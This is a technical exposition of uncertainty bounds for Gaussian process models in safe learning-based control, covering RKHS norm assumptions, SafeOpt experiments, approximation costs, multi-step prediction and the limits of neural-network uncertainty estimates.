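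In the one-reading example, $s^2 = 0.01$ and $R = 0.1$, so the second term is 3.26 for $\delta = 0.05$. A function with a value of 1 at $x = 0$ has a norm of at least 1, so $\beta$ must be at least 4.26. With a length scale of 2 and $\beta = 2$, the rule allowed the input 0.5, where the lower bound was 0.43. With the same data and kernel but $\beta = 4.26$, the lower bound falls to −0.17 and the rule rejects the input.

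A kernel like the squared exponential cannot make both kinds of guarantee true. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, point to a known result that a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the RKHS of the same kernel with probability 1. Such a function has an infinite RKHS norm, so neither formula gives a finite $\beta$ for it. The frequentist bound therefore doesn't cover these functions, although the credible interval is right on average for them.

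### What the frequentist bound assumes

Both formulas require $g$ to lie in the RKHS of the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel, this space contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere else. The step function in the previous section is not analytic, so neither formula applies to it. Dry friction and contact with the ground produce similar jumps in real robots.

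Tokmak and colleagues consider the assumption generally unrestrictive because, for many kernels, the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Such functions do exist, but their norms can grow without limit as the approximation improves. Fiedler and colleagues accept the assumption as a qualitative statement about how rich the space is, but call actual membership "much more stringent and delicate", since a function can belong to the space for one length scale and not for another. In an extreme case, a single bell-shaped bump with a length scale of 1 has a norm of 1 if the engineer assumes the correct length scale and 1.9 if she assumes 1.4. Above $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.414), the norm is infinite and the bump is no longer in the space.

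The engineer also needs a number $B$ at least as large as the RKHS norm, and this is the hardest premise to meet. Fiedler and colleagues review the many ways to express the norm. Some calculate it from the function's values at finitely many points, but these generally give lower bounds and need exact values. For translation-invariant kernels, it helps intuition to think of the norm as an energy that penalises high frequencies. However, they know of no realistic case in which an engineer could turn her knowledge of a system into a numerical upper bound. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, add that a suitable $B$ can be hard to find even when the function is known.

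In controller tuning, the norm may be very large because a small change in settings can greatly change how the physical system behaves. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant $a$ at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if $a = 0.9999$ but grows to about 22,000 if $a = 1.0001$. A performance measure based on this deviation therefore changes enormously over a tiny range of $a$, at the border between safe and unsafe settings.

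The noise assumption is milder. The noise must be sub-Gaussian with a known scale $R$, meaning that large errors are no more common than the tails of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$ would allow. Noise that stays between $-b$ and $b$ satisfies this with $R = b$. The noise must also average zero at each step, whatever happened before. Fiedler and colleagues consider the noise assumption harmless in many cases and easy to interpret. It can still fail for learned dynamics, for example when a gust of wind pushes a drone the same way for several readings in a row.

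Finally, the engineer has to fix the kernel before the experiment. If she refits the length scale during it, the function's norm changes, and a value of $B$ that was large enough may become too small.

### Experiments with beta and the norm

Few engineers have used either formula. Fiedler and colleagues list SafeOpt-type methods with $\beta$ fixed at 2, 3 or 4, and to their knowledge every earlier implementation relied on a rule of thumb like this. They acknowledge that these methods have worked on real systems, but they object that SafeOpt is meant for problems where even one unsafe trial is unacceptable, so an engineer cannot try several values of $\beta$ and keep one that causes no accidents.

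One experiment measured how often $\beta = 2$ fails, using 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 on the domain from −2 to 2. The kernel was a squared exponential with a length scale of about 0.14. Each function had 10,000 simulated data sets of 100 noisy readings, and the regression used the correct kernel. On average, the true function left the $\beta = 2$ uncertainty interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

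The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average. It would have been about 4,450 if every function had failed either always or never, so the results were not far from that extreme. This may be partly because the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered all inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the readings, the model's interval is about two prior standard deviations either side of zero whatever the data, so a function that leaves the interval there fails with every data set. The 27% therefore includes errors where the model had no data and its interval came almost entirely from the prior.

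The second experiment is closer to practice because it counts unsafe choices by SafeOpt itself. Fiedler and colleagues set a safety threshold for each function slightly below its average value and gave SafeOpt a valid Lipschitz constant. They ran it 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with $\beta = 2$, and then with the computed $\beta$, $\delta = 0.01$ and three different norm bounds. The true norm was again 10. The last column of the table shows how far the value of the best input found was above the safety threshold, as a share of the greatest possible distance.

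| Setting | Never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed $\beta$, $B = 2.5$ | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed $\beta$, $B = 10$ | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed $\beta$, $B = 20$ | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The paper's text reports 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000 for a single function with $\beta = 2$, 1,338 with $B = 2.5$ and none with the true norm. The table shows that these counts match the worst of the 100 functions. The average risk with $\beta = 2$ was 4%, about a seventh of the worst case but still far too high when an unsafe run can destroy a robot.

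With $B = 2.5$, the average rate of unsafe runs was 0.859%, below the 1% that $\delta$ allows, so this setting would have passed a test that pooled all the functions. But on the worst function, about one run in seven was unsafe. The frequentist bound has to hold for every function, whereas a credible interval gives something closer to a guarantee on the average.

With exactly the right norm, kernel and noise level, which no engineer would have, SafeOpt was safe but still never started exploring in 30% of runs. No run in a million was unsafe, which also suggests that the bound is much wider than a 1% failure rate requires.

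Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude from the same experiments that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if their safety depends on a numerical bound on the norm. They prefer to base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, which a later section covers.

### Why a very large norm bound does not help

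If the norm is unknown, choosing a huge $B$ as a precaution leaves the formulas valid, but it increases $\beta$ and so widens the interval everywhere, including at inputs the robot has already tried.

In the one-reading example, SafeOpt can extend its safe set from $x = 0$ only if the lower bound there, $0.990 - 0.0995\beta$, is above zero, so $\beta$ must be less than 9.95. Since the second term of $\beta$ is 3.26, $B$ must be below 6.7. With $B = 7$, the robot cannot leave its starting point after this reading, no matter how gently the true function varies.

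Repeating the measurement at the same input helps a little. With $B = 20$ and every reading equal to 1, the lower bound becomes positive after six readings. It is then only 0.04, so with a Lipschitz constant of 1 the safe set grows by 0.04 in each direction. Fiedler and colleagues allowed 20 trials per run, because each trial on a real machine takes time and causes wear. A robot that advanced this slowly would use up its trials near its starting point. In a similar example by Tokmak and colleagues, when the guessed norm was five times the true norm, the algorithm could not certify any input as safe.

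It is also not obvious what counts as a huge value. A bound of 20 was twice the true norm in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, but it would be far too small for the function that drops from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.05.

### Estimating the norm from data

The posterior mean is a function in the RKHS, and its norm can be computed exactly. As data accumulate, this norm approaches the true one, but usually from below, so using it directly as a bound would be unsafe. In *PACSBO*, a version of SafeOpt that estimates the norm, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to derive an upper bound from it. They train a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the norm of the posterior mean and the density of the data.

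PACSBO then checks the predicted norm by generating many random functions that pass through the readings, up to noise, and averaging their norms. The predicted norm has to exceed this average plus an allowance for having only finitely many functions. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable value was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method is therefore most cautious at the start, when large intervals hinder exploration most. PACSBO partly compensates by estimating separate norms for smaller regions around the data, where the function may be smoother.

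The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the expected norm of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate this assumption, especially functions with a very large norm observed at only a few inputs. They prove a guarantee for the norm estimate but leave proving the algorithm's safety to future work.

The 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues supplies that proof by assuming instead that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The algorithm draws 1,000 random functions and sorts them by norm. With the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next one as $B$. If the assumption holds, then with 99% confidence in the draw of random functions, $B$ is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. The interval holds with a probability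 of 99%, so the final guarantee of safety is about 89%, compared with the 99% SafeOpt offers when the norm is known.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two. But the researchers built these functions from random sums of kernel copies, much like the algorithm's own random functions, so the test gives little evidence about whether a real controller's performance fits the assumption. Reinforcement-learning simulations and a real pendulum provide better evidence. In six simulated tasks, the algorithm improved the controllers without a safety violation, while SafeOpt with a small guessed norm often violated the limits. On the pendulum, the algorithm tuned the controller for 30 iterations using only safe settings.

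Two details weaken the result. According to the proof, the algorithm always keeps the smallest estimate so far, so it never corrects an estimate that was once too low. Also, for noise of scale $\sigma$, the printed $\beta$ is valid for a regression with noise variance $\sigma$, but the printed regression uses $\sigma^2$. With the paper's $\sigma = 0.01$, a $\beta$ that matched the printed regression would have a noise term more than ten times as large.

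Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge their method's main limitation, writing that they are "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. Nobody can draw functions from the distribution that produced the real system, so their random functions amount to a prior. The method replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution of functions. This is an improvement because the data can then tighten the bound, but the guarantee is again an average over functions.

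### Trusting the prior

Another reply drops the RKHS norm and accepts the Bayesian assumption openly. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, assume that $g$ is a draw from the Gaussian process prior and that the noise is normal. They place an imaginary grid over the inputs and add up the failure probabilities at its $M$ points. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error at every input $x$ then satisfies

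$$|g(x)-\mu(x)| \leq \sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)}\;\sigma(x) + c$$

The extra term $c$ covers the gaps between grid points. It depends on how fast the true function, the posterior mean and the standard deviation can change, and a finer grid makes it smaller. Since $M$ is inside a logarithm, the multiplier grows slowly as the grid gets finer. With a grid spacing of 0.001 and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier is 4.8 for one input variable between 0 and 1, and 8.0 for four. So even if the prior is exactly right, two standard deviations are far from enough to cover all inputs at once.

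Computing $c$ requires a Lipschitz constant for $g$. Engineers can often get one from a simple physical model. If they can't, they can use a constant that Lederer and colleagues derive from the kernel, which holds with high probability for functions drawn from the prior. For a squared exponential kernel, this constant is proportional to the prior standard deviation divided by the length scale, apart from a logarithmic factor. If an engineer assumes too long a length scale, the posterior standard deviation and the Lipschitz constant will therefore both be too small, and she can't detect the error from the formula.

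Lederer and colleagues defend their assumption in the 2021 paper by arguing that the prior covers far more functions than the RKHS, which has probability zero under it. They overstate this coverage when they write that the sample functions of the squared exponential kernel include every continuous function. Draws from this prior can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but they are infinitely smooth, so a step is not among them. The smooth functions close to a steeply falling function together have positive probability under the prior, but if that probability is much smaller than $\delta$, the bound can fail for all of them and still be correct on average.

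Fiedler and colleagues reject this approach for SafeOpt because it treats the target function as random. Their objection matters less when an engineer has data from a real population, such as the measured dynamics of similar robots from a production line. She could then check whether the prior describes that population, which she can't do for a single new machine.

### Unknown hyperparameters

Both families of guarantee take the model's hyperparameters (the length scale, prior variance and noise variance) as given, although engineers usually refit them. Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect on SafeOpt with the computed $\beta$. They used Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions than the squared exponential, and set the length scale to four times its true value. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures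 contradict each other, since the average cannot exceed the worst case, but either would be well above the 1% target. With the right length scale, replacing the correct Matérn kernel with a squared exponential kernel made almost no difference to performance. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

Lederer and colleagues warn that refitting by maximum likelihood, the usual method, can produce an overconfident model, particularly in regions with few readings. They propose constraining the fit with the engineer's knowledge, so that the prior must allow values and slopes as large as she believes possible. A limit on slope is much easier to get from physics than an RKHS norm. However, the constraints are loose: by their formula, for one input variable on an interval one length scale long, the prior standard deviation may be less than a twentieth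 of the largest value the engineer expects, so a value she considers possible would be a twenty-standard-deviation event. The constraints exclude gross errors but do not ensure that the posterior variance is right.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, compute a region that contains the true hyperparameters with high probability, rather than relying on a single fit, and derive an error bound that holds across the region. When the data provide little information about the length scale, the region is large and the bound is wide, as one would want at the start of learning. The approach still needs the right family of kernels and a prior distribution over the hyperparameters, so it replaces the assumption that the hyperparameters are known with an assumption about their distribution.

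In their 2019 work on optimisation with unknown hyperparameters, Berkenkamp and colleagues shorten the length scale and raise the norm bound as the experiment goes on, so that the space of permitted functions eventually includes the true one. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the method does not show when this has happened and gives no safety guarantee before then.

Hadji and Szabó (2021), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors with Squared Exponential Covariance Kernel?*, studied credible sets after fitting the squared exponential kernel's scale by maximum likelihood. They proved, in a simplified regression model, that the sets are overconfident for a large and representative class of functions. Enlarging them by a logarithmic factor restores reliable coverage, but only for functions that meet an additional condition, so an engineer would have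 to know that her system meets it before relying on the enlarged sets.

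## Computing cost, approximation and prediction over several steps

Even with a scaling factor $\beta$ that she can trust, the engineer has to compute the standard deviation fast enough for the controller to use it. She also has to plan several steps ahead, although the bound covers only one prediction from a known state.

### The cost of exact regression

The formulas for the posterior mean and variance both contain the inverse of the $N \times N$ matrix $K + s^2I$, where $N$ is the number of readings. In practice, a computer factorises this matrix as $LL^T$, where $L$ has only zeros above its diagonal. Each of the roughly $N^2/2$ other entries of $L$ needs a sum of up to $N$ products, so the factorisation takes order $N^3$ operations. Ten times as many readings therefore require about a thousand times as many operations.

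After that, the computer can store the vector $v = (K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$, which is the same for every new input, and compute each mean $\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^T v$ with only $N$ multiplications. The variance has no such shortcut because $\mathbf{k}(x)$ appears on both sides of the inverse. For each new $x$, the computer solves $Lw = \mathbf{k}(x)$, which takes about $N^2/2$ multiplications, and obtains $\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - |w|^2$. With 10,000 readings, a mean takes 10,000 multiplications and a variance takes 50 million.

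Planners need many predictions. In their 2026 simulation of the cart and pole, Zhou and colleagues use a planner that tries 500 plans of 50 steps before every action. It does not compute variances for these plans. Computing them with an exact Gaussian process and 10,000 readings would take more than a trillion multiplications per action.

Memory also limits how many readings the computer can handle. At 8 bytes per number (double precision), the table takes 0.8 GB for 10,000 readings and 80 GB for 100,000. A robot that records 60 readings a second collects 10,000 in under three minutes and 100,000 in under half an hour. The computer also has to factorise the table again each time the engineer refits the kernel. Scampicchio and colleagues add that large tables tend to be ill-conditioned, which means rounding errors can spoil the factorisation.

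Newer solvers have removed the memory limit by computing kernel values in blocks as needed and never storing the whole table. They approach the solution by repeated multiplication, at order $N^2$ per round. In 2019 Ke Alexander Wang, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues used this approach on several graphics processors to train an exact Gaussian process on more than a million readings in under two hours. This helps more with training before deployment than with control, because each new variance requires solving another system. If conjugate gradients, the usual method, starts from zero and is stopped early, it overestimates the variance, which errs on the safe side, but the mean is also inexact.

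### Approximations and their variance

The crudest way to save computing time is to discard readings. Keeping $M$ of them reduces the computation to order $M^3$. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this may overestimate the uncertainty, which is safer than underestimating it. With a fixed kernel, removing a reading cannot lower the posterior variance. Another option is to divide the data among several small Gaussian processes and multiply their predicted distributions, but this can understate the uncertainty.

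Sparse approximations keep all the readings but summarise them through $M$ chosen inputs, called inducing points, which takes computation of order $NM^2$. The simplest version allows only functions that are weighted sums of kernel copies centred at the inducing points. Away from those points, its standard deviation can be far too small. In the earlier one-reading example, the reading was 1 at $x = 0$, the length scale was 1 and the noise variance was 0.01. With a single inducing point at 0, every function the model allows is a multiple of the same bump, which is nearly zero at $x = 3$. The model predicts 0.011 there, with a standard deviation of 0.0011. With $\beta = 2$ the lower bound is 0.009, so the rule allows an input three length scales from the only reading. Under the exact process, the standard deviation there is 1.00 and the rule rejects the input. Better sparse methods add back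 the prior variance that the inducing points cannot represent, so the rule rejects the input again.

Random Fourier features start from the fact that the squared exponential kernel is an average of cosines. With a prior variance of 1,

$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\theta(x-x'))\big] \approx \frac{2}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P/2}\cos(\theta_j(x-x'))$$

where the frequencies $\theta_j$ are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$. The sum on the right is the covariance of a linear model with $P$ features, the sines and cosines of $\theta_j x$, and independent normal weights. The engineer can therefore replace the $N \times N$ table with a $P \times P$ one. Each new reading costs order $P^2$ to add, and solving for the weights costs order $P^3$ however many readings there are. Zhou and colleagues use $P = 100$.

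An exact Gaussian process with this kernel stays uncertain far from its data however many readings it has, but the feature model can lose that uncertainty because it has only $P$ weights. If the readings determine $r$ of the $P$ independent combinations of weights, the remaining variance, averaged over a long stretch of inputs, is $1 - r/P$. When $r$ reaches $P$, the variance is zero everywhere, including places the robot has never visited.

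With $P = 100$ and $r = 95$, the typical standard deviation far away is 0.22 instead of 1. The feature model's predictions also need not return to zero there, so it might predict 0.5. With a safety threshold of 0 and $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is then about 0.05, and the robot is allowed to go there. A standard deviation of 1 would make the bound −1.5. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing the same tendency and warn that it makes a safety constraint overconfident. They keep the features for prediction but take the safety margin from conformal prediction.

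Quadrature Fourier features use frequencies from a numerical integration rule instead of random ones. In low dimensions they approximate the kernel much more accurately for the same $P$. But the usual rule needs a grid, so ten frequencies per input variable become 10,000 for the four state variables of a cart and pole. A finite sum of cosines also never settles at zero as the distance grows, so false correlations with distant readings return outside the region for which the engineer chose the rule.

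### Predicting several steps ahead

From a known state, a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the next state. The input to the second prediction is that distribution, not a point. Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, write the result as

$$p(x_2) = \int p(x_2 \mid x_1 = x)\,p(x_1 = x)\,dx$$

For each fixed $x$ the first factor is normal, but a mixture of normal distributions with different means generally is not. For example, a pendulum that is almost upright may fall left or right, so after a few steps its possible positions form two clusters with little between them.

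Moment matching, the most widely used approximation, replaces this mixture with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and repeats this at each step. Polymenakos and colleagues built an example in which it fails. Their system maps $x$ to $\operatorname{sign}(x)\,x^4$ if $|x| < 1$ and leaves $x$ unchanged otherwise. Trajectories that start between −1 and 1 shrink to zero, and the rest never move. They trained a Gaussian process on data from this system and drew 100 trajectories from it for each of several starting variances between 0.1 and 0.6. As the starting variance grew, more trajectories stayed away from zero, but the moment-matching interval shrank to almost zero width.

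For the function itself, with a starting variance of 0.6, about 20% of trajectories begin outside the interval from −1 to 1 and stay there. Repeated moment matching nevertheless reduces the variance to about 0.45, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.02 over the first four steps, and to practically zero after the fifth. Each step replaces the distribution with a normal one, which moves some of the trapped 20% back towards the middle, where the next step shrinks their values.

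Moment matching also usually treats the model's errors at different steps as independent, although they tend to persist from one step to the next. If the same error occurs at each of 50 steps and the errors simply add up, the total is 50 times the error of one step. Independent errors of that size would typically add up to about 7 times the error of one step.

Koller and colleagues construct their ellipsoids without assuming independence, using a bound that holds at all inputs at once. With probability $1-\delta$, the ellipsoids therefore contain the state at every step of every plan. Safety requires this kind of guarantee over the whole trajectory, although theirs covers a system without random disturbances.

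The predicted interval can widen quickly over several steps. Suppose a system has one state variable, the known model carries deviations forward unchanged, $\beta\sigma$ is 0.05 at every step, and the unknown part can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. The radius of the interval then obeys $r_{t+1} = 1.2\,r_t + 0.05$. It reaches 0.37 after five steps and 1.30 after ten, 26 times the one-step value. Much of this growth is artificial, since a real controller would correct deviations as they arose, so Koller and colleagues let the plan include feedback. If the correction halves each deviation through the known model, the radius in this example never exceeds about 0.18.

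The method overestimates the possible error more as the number of state variables grows. It encloses a box of possible errors in an ellipsoid, which in four dimensions has about five times the box's volume, and then encloses the sum of two ellipsoids in a third. In the pendulum simulation, planning four steps ahead gave the best exploration. At five steps, the last ellipsoid was so large that it made planning too cautious. Even these results used $\beta = 2$ instead of the theoretical value, so the proof does not apply to them.

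Polymenakos and colleagues bound the Gaussian process's own trajectories. Let $e_t$ be the distance between such a trajectory and the predicted state $\hat x_t$, and let $I_t$ be the box of states within a radius $R_t$ of that prediction. Slightly simplified, their theorem is

$$\Pr(e_{t+1} > R_{t+1}) \leq \Pr(e_t > R_t) + \Pr\Big(\max_{x \in I_t}|\hat x_{t+1} - f(x,u_t)| > R_{t+1}\Big)$$

The trajectory can fall outside the next box because it had already left the current one, or because some state in the current box leads too far away. The engineer chooses each radius so that the total probability of leaving the boxes stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and ten steps, each step may add only about 0.005. The intervals widened as they should in the example where moment matching failed.

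This bound is cautious because it considers the worst state in the box at every step, however unlikely that state is. Computing it requires a search whose worst-case complexity is exponential in the number of state variables. The guarantee is weaker than Koller and colleagues' because it holds for each step separately and assumes that the true system is a draw from the Gaussian process, with no model mismatch. A controller that passes the check is safe for the learned model, but its safety on the robot depends on the assumptions about the prior discussed in the previous section.

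### Constraints on sampled dynamics

A planner can also simulate a plan on many possible versions of the system instead of using regions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws $M$ functions from the Gaussian process prior and clips each to the current confidence intervals as data arrive. It accepts a control policy only if the policy's expected total cost stays below a tightened limit on every one of the $M$ systems. The costs measure unsafe behaviour, such as the energy a car loses in collisions. This method avoids both faults of moment matching, because each sampled function keeps its errors from step to step and the simulated trajectories can split into clusters.

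The proof needs at least one sampled function to lie within a distance $\zeta$ of the true one everywhere. For a system with $n$ state variables and an RKHS norm of at most $B$ in each component, the chance that a single draw does so is at least

$$p = \exp\big(-n(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \phi(\zeta))\big)$$

where $\exp(-\phi(\zeta))$ is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean prior stays within $\zeta$ of zero at every input. To get at least one such function with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that $M \geq \ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$.

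For ordinary values, such as four state variables, a prior variance of 1, $B = 1$, $\zeta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $M$ is more than five billion. This is because, even at a single input, a random function is within 0.01 of zero with a probability of only 0.008, so $\phi(\zeta)$ is at least 4.8.

A distance of $\zeta = 0.01$ may not be small enough either. Vignola and colleagues tighten the cost limit by $\zeta\sqrt{n}\,T^2C/\sigma_w$, where $T$ is the number of steps, $C$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. With $n = 4$, $T = 50$, $C = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, the tightening is 500, although no episode can cost more than 50. So $\zeta$ would have to be at least ten times smaller, and $M$ even larger.

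The experiments used 30 samples, which is enough to satisfy the formula with $\delta = 0.05$ only if $p$ is at least 0.095. Vignola and colleagues call their bound a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. In simulated pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, with five runs of each, their method stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. A version that checked only the posterior mean exceeded the limit in both tasks.

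The main runs also departed from the theory by drawing a new independent sample at every step, which is faster but again assumes that errors do not persist. In a separate comparison, neither this shortcut nor the sampling covered by the main proof produced violations. Drawing new whole functions from the posterior in each episode led to small violations on the cart and pole. The results are encouraging for these two tasks, but they do not follow from the theorem.

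The guarantee limits the expected cost of an episode, not the cost of every episode. On a real remote-controlled race car, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and set the cost budget to allow light contact with the tyres that served as obstacles.

### Margins that depend on the control input

Wang and colleagues' quadrotor method kept the margin constant while the filter searched for the permitted input closest to the desired one. If the unknown part of the dynamics depends on the input $u$ as well as the state $x$, the standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$ of an ordinary Gaussian process varies with $u$ through the kernel, and the set of permitted inputs can split into separate regions.

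Suppose the robot has tried $u = -1$ and $u = 1$ at the current state. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the length scale for inputs is 0.5. Let the predicted value $B$ in the barrier condition be 1 for every input, with a margin of $2\sigma$. The filter then permits only inputs within about 0.26 of −1 or 1. If the desired input is 0.1, the closest permitted input is about 0.74, but a solver that improves its answer in small steps from −1 will stop at about −0.74. Koller and colleagues had a related difficulty when they let their planner choose the starting state as well as the inputs, and they ran the solver from 25 random initial guesses each time.

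Zhou and colleagues avoid this with a margin that stays constant during the search. They also use features that make the learned model linear in $u$, apart from a constant, because a curved prediction would complicate the search even with a constant margin. Their filter took an average of 0.38 milliseconds for the cart and pole and 0.44 for the quadrotor. With ordinary random Fourier features, which mix the state and the input, it took 2.51 and 3.27 milliseconds. Both versions had a constant margin, so these times measure the benefit of the linear model but not how much time an input-dependent margin would add.

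The permitted inputs can form a single convex set even when the margin depends on the input. With Zhou and colleagues' features, the posterior variance would be quadratic in $u$, and $\sigma$ would be the length of a vector that is affine in $u$. If $h$ is linear in the state, the permitted set is then convex, and standard solvers handle it well. Unlike a constant margin, this margin could be smaller for familiar inputs. But the variance would still come from a finite set of features, so it would tend to be too small.

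### High-dimensional inputs

The race car has 7 state variables and 2 control inputs. To compensate for delays, Vignola and colleagues gave the model a window of recent measurements and inputs, which totals 45 numbers. They consider an input of this size hard for Gaussian processes. They had collected 25,000 transitions before learning began, and the kernel matrix alone for that many would take 5 GB.

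Standard kernels calculate similarity from distance, and distances become less informative as the number of variables grows. For two random points in a 45-dimensional cube with sides of 1, the squared distance averages 7.5. With a length scale of 1, their kernel value is typically about 0.02, so a reading at one point provides almost no information about the other. The robot would need readings close to every state it was meant to visit. A longer length scale would shrink the margins, but only by assuming a smoother function.

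The pixel distance between camera images can also be a poor measure of how far an object has moved. If the pole in a cart-and-pole image is a thin white line on black and moves sideways by slightly more than its own width, the old and new lines no longer overlap. The pixel distance is then already as large as if the pole had crossed the whole image, so a squared exponential kernel on the pixels treats both movements as equally large. Deep kernels address this by applying the kernel to features that a neural network has learned, so the posterior variance also depends on the network.

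## Why a trained network does not state its own uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that some models, such as deep networks, "can not directly output the uncertainty". This would rule out using a neural network as the dynamics model and taking the safety margin from its own output. They give no argument for the claim, and whether it is true depends on what "directly output" means.

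A network that outputs a single predicted value doesn't report a variance. An engineer can easily add a variance output, but it would typically describe noise in the data, not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Ordinary loss functions don't reward an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Probability theory defines a posterior distribution over the network's weights, but ordinary training doesn't compute it.

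### Networks with a variance output

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over the observed pairs of inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$. If the loss is the squared error, the network learns to predict the average outcome at each input.

In 1994 David Nix and Andreas Weigend gave a network a second output, $s^2(x)$, for the variance. They trained both outputs with the loss

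$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,s^2(x)}$$

which is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $s^2(x)$ gives to the outcome. The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises errors that are large compared with it. At any one input, the loss is lowest when $s^2$ equals the average squared error there. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the predicted mean is exact, the best $s$ is 0.1. If the predicted mean is off by 0.2, the best $s^2$ is 0.01 + 0.04, so $s$ is 0.22.

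The variance output can therefore include some model error as well as noise, but only error that appears in the training readings. A flexible network may have no such error, because it can fit every reading exactly. The loss then falls without limit as $s$ shrinks to zero. Engineers prevent this by stopping training early or setting a minimum variance, but neither remedy measures how much the network has left to learn.

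Suppose a drone has flown at speeds of 0 to 2 and 6 to 8 metres per second, and the noise in its drag measurements has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both ranges. The training loss is a sum over the readings, so it has no term for a speed of 4 metres per second. The loss is therefore the same whether the network's predicted standard deviation $s$ at that speed is 0.05, 1 or 0.001. The value it predicts after training depends on its architecture, its random starting weights and the optimiser. Since trained networks tend to interpolate smoothly, $s$ will probably be close to 0.05. If the true drag at 4 metres per second differs from the prediction by 0.6, the error is about 12 times $s$. A Gaussian process with a length scale of 0.5 metres per second would be almost as uncertain there as before it had any data, because the nearest readings are four length scales away.

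### What the loss can reward

The gap in the drone's data is an example of a more general problem. Training minimises the average loss over observed pairs of $x$ and $y$. As the data increase, a sufficiently flexible network that minimises this loss approaches a function that depends only on the distribution of $y$ at each $x$, such as its mean or variance. But epistemic uncertainty also depends on which readings the engineer has collected. If one engineer tests the drone with 10 flights and another tests it with 10,000, they train their networks towards the same target, although the first should be far less certain. An output that reaches this target therefore cannot measure epistemic uncertainty.

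The argument's weak point is the step about increasing data, because no real network reaches the limit. The outputs of a network trained on 10 flights depend on those 10 flights, and they may happen to be related to how much the network has left to learn. The argument shows only that the loss does nothing to make the outputs match that amount.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) makes the difficulty more precise by splitting expected loss into two parts. It uses proper scoring rules, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster predicts the true probabilities. One part of the expected loss is irreducible and comes from randomness, and the other comes only from imperfect knowledge. For example, if a forecaster gives a fair coin a 0.75 probability of heads, the expected logarithmic loss is 0.837, of which 0.693 is irreducible and 0.144 comes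 from the wrong prediction. The engineer would like to know the second part, but she would need the true probability to calculate it, and if she had that she could correct the prediction.

### A coin with three heads in four tosses

Some researchers have tried to get around this by training a network to output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, Beta$(a,b)$, over the unknown probability of heads. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and it narrows as $a+b$ grows. A wide distribution is supposed to mean that the network has seen too little data. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined whether the usual losses produce this behaviour in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, using coin tossing as their simplest case.

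Suppose a coin lands heads in three of four tosses. This is weak evidence about the coin, since a fair one gives at least three heads 31% of the time. With a uniform prior, Bayes' theorem gives a Beta(4,2) distribution for the probability of heads, which is suitably wide. The logarithmic loss can score the mean of a distribution, or it can score each probability in the distribution separately and average the losses. The table gives both scores per toss, where lower is better.

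| Reported distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Loss of the averaged prediction | Averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,2) | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| Beta(3,1) | 0.75 | 0.194 | 0.562 | 0.708 |
| Beta(300,100) | 0.75 | 0.022 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
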